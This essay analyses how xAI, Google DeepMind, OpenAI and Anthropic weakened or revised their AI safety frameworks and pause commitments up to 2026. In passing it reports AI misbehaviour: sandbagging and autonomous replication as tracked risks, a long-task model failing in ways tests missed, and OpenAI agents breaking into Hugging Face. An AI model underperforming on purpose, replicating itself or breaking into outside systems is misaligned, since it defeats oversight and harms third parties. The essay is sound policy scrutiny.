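In February 2025, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, outsiders who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The August version has no such commitment. xAI wrote instead that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which is a much weaker check than letting them test the safeguards. xAI also changed "would" to "may" in other places. For example, it had committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", and now it "may notify" them.

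Google DeepMind changed more between versions 2.0 and 3.0:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Threshold for hacking | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Threshold for biological and similar weapons | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a self-replicating agent | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
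| Safety cases | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Monitoring after release | Four listed kinds of evidence | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | Can weigh the risk a model adds relative to competitors' models |

Although the "2x" in version 2.0 was only an example, readers who thought AI research was moving 1.8 times as fast as in 2020–2024 could use it to argue that Google DeepMind was close to its threshold. The later wording, "substantially" faster than "historical rates", could mean 1.2 times or 5 times, and the company can pick which years to compare with. Removing the councils' names also makes the company's claims harder to challenge. A journalist can ask whether the AGI Safety Council reviewed a model, but almost any meeting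 of managers might count as an "appropriate governance function".

These changes could have innocent explanations. Google DeepMind may have found that nobody can measure the pace of AI research well enough to say when it has doubled. Stelling and colleagues add that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. They object that neither company published a log of its changes with reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a policy was adapted or weakened.

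In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with updating its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. But the reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds and found it unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of the executives. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

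### OpenAI's framework since 2023

OpenAI labelled its December 2023 framework a beta version and replaced it in April 2025. The new version is stricter in some places and looser in others.

Press coverage focused on the rule for releasing models. Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk", and that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" one after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its safeguards brought the score down to medium. The company previously had to grade the remaining risk and could release a model only if the grade was medium or lower. It now has to conclude instead that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

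Fortune also reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, but it left out the conditions attached to the competitor clause.

The clearest removal was persuasion, which OpenAI tracked in 2023 as a dangerous capability with its own thresholds. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, and it decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It said it would handle the problem through its specification of how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

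Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He quoted the old Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests. He agreed that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but thought no such response could cope with a model that persuasive. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the company's argument, and it recommended reinstating persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the argument about the Critical threshold is a good one. Restrictions on campaigning apply to users who break rules after a release, so OpenAI can't use them to decide when a model is too persuasive to release.

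OpenAI also dropped the "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk that it had included in the 2023 version, which described its own list of risks as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version has a set of Research Categories, covering risks that OpenAI doesn't yet track formally. These include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and autonomous replication. They also include nuclear and radiological dangers, which OpenAI had tracked fully in 2023. The categories are useful, but the workstream was meant to find risks that weren't on any list. OpenAI is not unusual here, since Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 0% for their commitments to identify unknown risks, and the other three no more than 10%.

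But OpenAI also added Safeguards Reports, which describe how it designed a model's protections and checked that they work, and renamed its capability reports. It wrote much more about possible misalignment in models that its staff use before release. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found this much better than the "one extremely frustrating sentence on alignment" in the old version, though he considered the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

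Comparing versions of a framework doesn't reveal every change, because a company can reorganise its staff without editing the text. In 2023, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which was to run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

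Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, whose contents page lists tiers of risk for "harmful manipulation". The document is for legal compliance, so the tiers may reflect what regulators asked for rather than a change of mind. Still, they make it harder to argue that nobody can usefully define levels of this risk.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because the current approach was no longer enough for its models. It had already begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and to monitor many more of its training runs. These rules were stricter, but OpenAI announced them in a blog post, which it can replace more quietly than a framework.

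OpenAI's wording about its Safety Advisory Group became slightly more hedged between 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that the group "reviews" whether safeguards are sufficient. In November 2026, it wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This might not be a retreat, because the November post also covers decisions during research, which the 2025 sentence didn't, and a blog post doesn't amend the framework. But a reader who knew only the November text would think the group had a weaker role than it had in 2025.

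### The tone of OpenAI's essays

Frameworks are fairly dry, so a change in how worried a company sounds is easier to see in its strategy essays. The tone of OpenAI's essays has gone from technical to alarmed, then to relaxed, and recently back to alarmed.

In its 2022 post on alignment research, OpenAI described a plan to train AI assistants with human feedback and then have them help with the research, and acknowledged that the approach had limits. The following year, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems got closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. It said that some experts thought the dangers of AGI were fictitious, but that it would "operate as if these risks are existential". That July, it announced the Superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike.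 It gave the team four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The Superalignment announcement expressed the most concern of the three texts and was also the most specific, with a deadline and resources that outsiders could ask about later.

By March 2025, the tone had changed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it made sense to treat current systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. It did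 this through "iterative deployment", which means releasing models gradually and studying what happens.

This is a real argument for changing the policy. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should usually be small enough to learn from. But a steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in danger. For example, a model that can help with nine of the ten steps in making a weapon may be fairly harmless, while its slightly better successor is not.

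Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He had worked on GPT-2, and pointed out that OpenAI released it in stages and shared lessons along the way, which is what it now calls iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the essay tipped the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The essay doesn't state such a rule. But if a company attributes its past caution to an outdated theory, employees who want to delay a release will probably have to argue harder.

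The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, makes a related complaint in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It finds the essay's message about the pace of progress confusing and objects that the essay overlooks difficulties with alignment that OpenAI had explicitly acknowledged before. Someone who read only the new essay could easily miss this omission. OpenAI would have had good reason to say so if it had solved these difficulties, though the omission doesn't show that it stopped believing in them.

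In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with several assumptions in OpenAI's essay, but he thinks it is mostly very good and explains the company's thinking in excellent detail. He quotes its sentence about GPT-2 with the word "disproportionate", where OpenAI's page now has "outsized". OpenAI seems to have softened the wording after publication, perhaps because "disproportionate" implied that its caution had been a mistake.

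OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience did show that people can learn from using a model, but it also showed that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed something, which is a reason to be careful about the first deployment.

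A month later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing too. This is a problem for the 2025 argument, because a company can't wait to learn from releasing a model if the model can do damage during training.

By September, OpenAI was asking for evidence of safety at an earlier stage, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.) According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a team writes its argument that a run is safe, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time,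 training pauses automatically.

This nearly reverses the burden of proof that Brundage complained about, at least for training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time, and that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models by staff or the public.

The most dramatic statement came at the start of December, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI said it would be better to give up on superintelligence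 than to risk losing control of humanity's future.

The tone here is at least as alarmed as in anything OpenAI wrote in 2023, but this is a recommendation for the whole industry and leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify those OpenAI has published. The September guidelines are much less dramatic but specify who can stop a training run, so they are better evidence of a plan.

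### The July 2026 index on pause commitments

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. Some cited what competitors might do. The reviewers called this a moving goalpost and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute collected public documents and surveyed the companies. Five responded, including all four that the institute says weakened their pledges. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, using their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that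 the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns.

The claim about pause pledges doesn't depend much on the grading, because anyone can compare the texts. But "weakened or voided" covers very different edits. Anthropic removed its general pledge to pause, while OpenAI kept its requirement for safeguards and added a clause that lets it relax the requirement under certain conditions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates OpenAI's text, which allows the company to relax its requirements only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

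The panel graded the companies on more than their retreats. Anthropic led five of the six areas, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. One of the five was safety frameworks, where the Future of Life Institute gave it a B- but also told it to reverse its change on pausing. The grade and the criticism are compatible, because a framework can still be more detailed than its rivals' after losing its best-known promise.

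The only company reply in Axios' report is from Mistral, which complained that the index penalises developers who let customers run and modify their models, an objection unrelated to pausing. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the finding doesn't account for OpenAI's pauses in training later that year.

### Telling learning from retreat

A sincere company will sometimes weaken a promise because it has learned the promise was a bad one. One sign of this is that the company published its reasons. Stelling and colleagues contrast the unexplained edits at xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment, which Anthropic explained publicly at length.

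Reasons are easy to write, so they count for more when they have checkable consequences. OpenAI's five criteria have such consequences because they apply to every capability. If new research shows that AI persuasion causes severe, irreversible harm, OpenAI should start tracking it again or explain why not.

When companies don't explain their edits, outsiders have to reconstruct them. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded in August that OpenAI had reorganised its page on safety standards. Newer posts had replaced the April 2025 Preparedness Framework among the featured documents. A tracker can't show why a page changed, and OpenAI may simply have wanted to feature its latest work.

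The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that was only correcting mistakes would tighten some rules and loosen others. All seven Google DeepMind changes in the table above made its framework less specific or more permissive. The chance of this would be 1 in 128 if each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, but that figure is unfair to Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues were listing changes that had lowered its scores, and one decision to shorten the document could explain several of them. A fair count would include the additions that the Future of Life Institute praised. OpenAI's 2025 revision contains changes in both directions, which fits better with a company learning from its mistakes, although a company could also add small improvements to hide a retreat.

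The timing of a change is most revealing when the rule is about to restrict the company. Loosening a threshold shortly before launching a model that it would have held back is much more suspicious than loosening one that no model will reach for years. But a company also learns most about a rule when it first has to apply it, so late changes aren't always retreats. OpenAI announced its plan to revise the Preparedness Framework only eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached the Critical level, which looks bad on timing alone. The changes it described, however, made its work slower and more expensive, with monitoring adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra had met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, without waiting for a new one.

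Another useful test is whether a new provision would catch the same problems as the one it replaced. OpenAI's renamed capability reports pass easily, since they do the same job as the old ones. xAI's replacement fails because it offers to let red teams read documents instead of testing its safeguards.

Some replacements are harder to judge because they fulfil only part of the original commitment. In September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements OpenAI signed in November give its four evaluators only the access that each evaluation needs. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

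Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but said they fell short of what Altman had pledged. He was more troubled that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention the pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to full access. That is possible, because two months is not long to arrange something so intrusive. But the pledge had no deadline, so if OpenAI never brings it up again, no one will be able to say when it was broken.

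## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop building or releasing more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind, so it at least had a trigger, whereas Altman's pledge had no deadline. Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, before reaching the capability levels at which it expected the promise to become very burdensome. People who follow the company closely still disagree about whether it broke its word.

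### The promise and its exceptions

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant AI Safety Level. Scaling meant any broad increase in capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic had to secure a model against theft and escape before training it to a new level, because merely possessing such a model could be dangerous, and had to protect it against misuse before releasing it. Anthropic expected the requirements for the next level, ASL-3, to be "difficult, binding constraints".

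Competitors' behaviour was almost never grounds for an exception to the pause commitment. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", as quoted by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. An example was "a clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it.

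Anthropic widened the clause in October 2024 to cover any competitor that went ahead without equivalent safeguards, which is much more ordinary than an extreme emergency. But *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader of the announcement would not have guessed that the exception had grown.

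Anthropic also told governments about the promise. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government's interest in such policies, describes the measures as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and calls the pause commitment perhaps the most notable of them.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 has no general pledge to pause. Anthropic also moved some of its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The main one is security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, roughly level four of five on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic used to set out requirements for two levels beyond its current models, and now does so for one. It had also promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would produce an "affirmative case" explaining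 how it had made the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise, but it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at a higher threshold.

Both the old and the new policy let Anthropic's precautions depend on its competitors, but Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if others did less. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, because the old policy defaulted to the higher level of protection.

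Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in operation. It promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. It also added a rule that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the risk report when a decision rests partly on a comparison with competitors' risks. An outside expert has to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a significant amount. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments.

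Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and by the July version it had made the threshold for automated AI research more precise. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. A model now also reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold matters because Anthropic's surviving promise to delay while it has a significant lead applies to models that can automate AI research.

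### Karnofsky's defence

The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says the policies were originally meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about what the risks were. He says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal", and that none of the three goals depended on the commitments being ironclad.

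The record mostly supports him on what the designers wanted. METR's 2023 introduction to the idea, which he quotes, already allowed a cautious company to keep scaling if others raced ahead. His later paper on if-then commitments included a similar clause. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) described the company's "primary goal" as turning safety concepts into practical guidelines and showing that they could work as standards, without mentioning a pause. But a company still owes what it promised, even if the promise wasn't its main goal, just as a shop that offers refunds to attract customers still owes the refunds.

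Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when the target was hard but achievable. Making Claude resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next major thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work so much that it would amount to a pause.

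He says this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to judge that safeguards were on track. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost and, as far as he could see, with little public benefit. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. He thinks a risk report should be easier to write honestly if its findings don't automatically force the company to stop or slow down.

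This is some of the best evidence that people inside Anthropic took the policy seriously. If the rule had been only for show, it wouldn't have put pressure on anyone, because staff could have declared the threshold crossed and carried on. Karnofsky's account is also more believable because it is unflattering to the company. He works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so he has an interest in defending it, but not in inventing pressure on its safety judgements.

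The LessWrong user aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same testimony. If a company is tempted to misjudge its models to avoid pausing, she argued, that casts doubt on its ability to govern itself, and removing the pause commitment does nothing about the conflict between safety and commercial success. Karnofsky replied that he was describing psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, and that feeling it doesn't mean a company's governance has failed. That is true, but a company can reduce such pressure and keep the commitment, for example by having an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Karnofsky says Anthropic wants outside review as soon as possible but hasn't promised it yet because suitable reviewers are scarce and would have great power to criticise the company based on secret information.

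His last argument is that such a policy would not make any frontier company pause alone for a significant time. He thinks some competitors would use a pause by Anthropic to raise money and recruit, and that the pause might not work as a warning. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but more than nine months later it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", and fears that pausing there would look like crying wolf.

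Karnofsky's prediction is partly about his own company, Anthropic, which could have made it false. There has been at least one partial counterexample since then, when OpenAI's framework required the company to slow work on Astra that August. Karnofsky's wording allows for this because he was talking about significant slowing. He also doesn't rule out supporting a unilateral pause. He has a private document on the circumstances that would justify one, but he doubts that anyone can define them in advance well enough to commit to them.

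### Whether staff called the policy binding

Critics argue that Anthropic's employees described the policy as binding, that other people relied on those descriptions, and that a commitment isn't real if the company can revise it at will. They conclude that Anthropic misled people, broke a promise, or both.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. (Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.) Some also told him that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make its systems secure against state-backed hackers.

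Most of those conversations were private, but one exchange was public. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold on the second page, and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the exchange and much of the argument around it.

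Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been explaining the policy's conditions for a pause, and had made no claim about whether Anthropic would later change them. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a user it has committed never to share private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy a week later and shares them. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic kept the promise for more than two years and announced the change before acting on it. But Habryka is right about the original exchange. The critic asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a complete answer would have mentioned that Anthropic could change the conditions.

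Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought this exchange was a bad example but accepted the general complaint. He said that much of the first version and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 "presented a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. He said this showed poor judgement, and included himself among those who had, in hindsight, acted poorly. Karnofsky also says Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from the criticism and calls his statements over the years clear and consistent.

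Anthropic's own documents are better evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation. It used the phrase "binding constraints" in 2023 and the word "unilaterally" in what it wrote for the British government. In July 2026, it described the old policy as a commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits the escape clause, but it is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's view that the unilateral commitment was only implied.

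### Who relied on it

It is harder to show who relied on the promise, and how much. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, asked Anthropic's staff whether the company had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people concerned about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. He thought the company might also have used them to attract investors, but couldn't confirm this.

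Thomas replied that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, but he thought the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. He expected that staff had sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the commitments were meant to show lawmakers that such rules could work. He declined to comment on fundraising.

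Ruben Bloom, a colleague of Habryka's at LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. After that story was abandoned, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka says that when people told him America had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the weights. They would then cite Anthropic's security commitments as proof that a company could prevent this. If they were planning around protection that Anthropic could not realistically provide, the promise did some damage before Anthropic withdrew it.

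Karnofsky accepts that there is probably some truth in such claims, but says he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what, and who made important decisions because of it. Asking for specifics is reasonable. Somebody who took a job at Anthropic in 2024 because of the pause commitment could say so, and a dozen such accounts would be much better evidence than general statements that people based career decisions on it. But these people might be reluctant to come forward, particularly if they still work there.

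The largest claim is Habryka's estimate that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety went into plans based on if-then commitments, such as building tests for dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky disputes this, arguing that interest in tests came before the policies and that most people in the field work on neither. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated some of his ratios. The tests are useful even without a commitment to pause, so the people who build them haven't necessarily wasted their time.

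### Can a revisable promise bind anyone?

Habryka's third claim is that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that "we can revise anytime" doesn't describe what happened, because he started pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work.

This kind of friction gives a revisable promise some force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that revising its policy would put a burden of 4 on Anthropic, counting lost trust, staff time and bad press. Anthropic would accept a safeguard with a burden of 2, but it would revise the policy to avoid a long pause with a burden of 50. The promise binds the company only when keeping it is less burdensome than revising it. This roughly matches what happened, since Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements at what it calls reasonable cost and removed later requirements that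 looked prohibitively burdensome. Habryka's claim is therefore too strong in general but right about the pause, which was the part people cared about most.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad, and he wants revisions to involve somewhat less friction than this one did. His worry that companies afraid of admitting mistakes will keep bad policies is fair, but outside criticism is a large part of what makes a voluntary policy hard to abandon. Mowshowitz objects that Karnofsky is complaining about the enforcement mechanism itself, since the threat was always that people would be angry if Anthropic broke its commitments.

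Critics also have to decide whether they are accusing Anthropic of breaking a commitment or of misleading people by calling the policy a commitment when Anthropic could revise it. The first accusation holds only if the policy's own terms did not allow the change. Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy from the start, and said it would make "course corrections" as it learned more. Readers could reasonably have taken this to mean new tests and better safeguards. As aysja argued, they would not have expected it to cover removing the if-then commitments, which many of them saw as the point of the policy.

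Anthropic never invoked the escape clause, so the clause doesn't settle the matter in its favour. Anthropic says in its July 2026 version that the situation the clause was meant for "has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for. So it replaced the rule in advance instead of keeping it and applying the exception if the situation arose.

Karnofsky had considered waiting and invoking the clause. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because invoking the clause at the last moment might have taught competitors that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He may be right about competitors, but removing the commitment early could teach them much the same thing.

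The charge of misleading people seems to be the better-supported one. Staff statements, company documents and the concessions by Thomas and Karnofsky all support it, and it doesn't depend on what counts as a commitment. It is less clear whether anybody misled people on purpose. Karnofsky recalls that in 2023 he already thought some security goals were unachievable if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported including them anyway, expecting companies to object to anything impractical and hoping to "figure something out" later. In Bratman's terms, a goal that its supporters believe is unachievable is an aspiration, even if it appears in a list of requirements. But Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic then, and Habryka says that many employees he spoke to firmly believed the security goals were achievable.

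### Two outside assessments

Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding very little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

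They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic probably won't cause one by saying in a risk report that the danger is too high and then justifying the release. They worried about this less than other people did because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They also suggest promises that would have burdened Anthropic little and didn't depend on its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither would have made Anthropic lose to them, so competition can't explain why it left these promises out, though lack of time might.

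Mowshowitz is harsher, although he gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change in advance. He thinks Anthropic broke promises that people relied on, which made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He writes that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", and he wants Anthropic's employees to stop using the word "commitment". Karnofsky argues that governments can more easily require what companies already do, but Mowshowitz points out that this is a reason for companies to commit to more.

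Mowshowitz and Habryka agree more than the tone of their assessments suggests. Both prefer an honest retreat to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept. Mowshowitz says that almost nobody, even among those who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should do so just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right. Both still want Anthropic to lose some trust over it, as people normally do when they break a promise for a good reason.

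Mowshowitz has also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and doing so significantly harms its own interests.

### Who saw it coming

Many people said afterwards that they had expected this. Such claims are worth much more if the person made a specific prediction beforehand that could have turned out wrong.

METR's 2023 text anticipated that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It proposed that a company could continue scaling only after exhausting other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that "its scaling is no longer safe", or words to that effect. METR expected a company to raise this alarm when it made the exception. Anthropic instead removed its pause commitment in a planned revision, without claiming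 that today's models were very dangerous. Karnofsky now thinks the text overestimated how clearly tests would show danger and how much governments would want to act. Version 3.0 keeps a small part of METR's idea. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to describe in its risk report what it did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

Habryka's prediction was more specific. He says he repeatedly told people that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, because no company working at that speed could keep out state-backed hackers. He says employees dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts. His account is from memory, though he names another researcher who he thinks can confirm it. A related disagreement is on the public record. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments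 would at some point force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. According to Mowshowitz, the market was near 0% in April 2026. This is the best kind of evidence about foresight, because both sides stated their views in advance and either could have been proved wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also claimed credit. After version 3.0 came out, he wrote that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked people to notice that "Eliezer was right to call it empty". His claim is plausible, since his general pessimism about AI companies is well known. But the post, which Mowshowitz quotes, is from 2026 and doesn't cite an earlier statement about this policy. Without a dated statement from before the change, the claim shouldn't count as a successful forecast the way Habryka's market does.

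His word "empty" also overstates the case, because the policy led many departments to work on jailbreaks, even if its most expensive promise was empty. Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due", with one exception he could recall. The ASL-3 safeguards look like another exception, unless he would say they weren't expensive enough to count. He also asks readers to judge his cynicism only by final outcomes, and not to count promises or early signs of hope against him. That is sensible for promises, but without a deadline, a critic can always say that the company just hasn't reneged yet.

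### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic released version 3.0 during a confrontation with the Pentagon, which had given the company an ultimatum over military use of its models. The timing makes it natural to suspect that Anthropic weakened its policy under government pressure.

Most of the evidence is against the idea that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment to please the Pentagon. Karnofsky began arguing for the change a year earlier. Thomas says that discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been circulating for at least three months. Both are insiders, but many colleagues would know if their accounts were false. Dropping the commitment also wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because a promise about when to train and release models doesn't determine what the military may do with them. Anthropic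 didn't back down in the confrontation, and even Mowshowitz gives it credit for that. If it had been giving up its safety policy to please the Pentagon, it would probably have started with the policy the Pentagon was complaining about.

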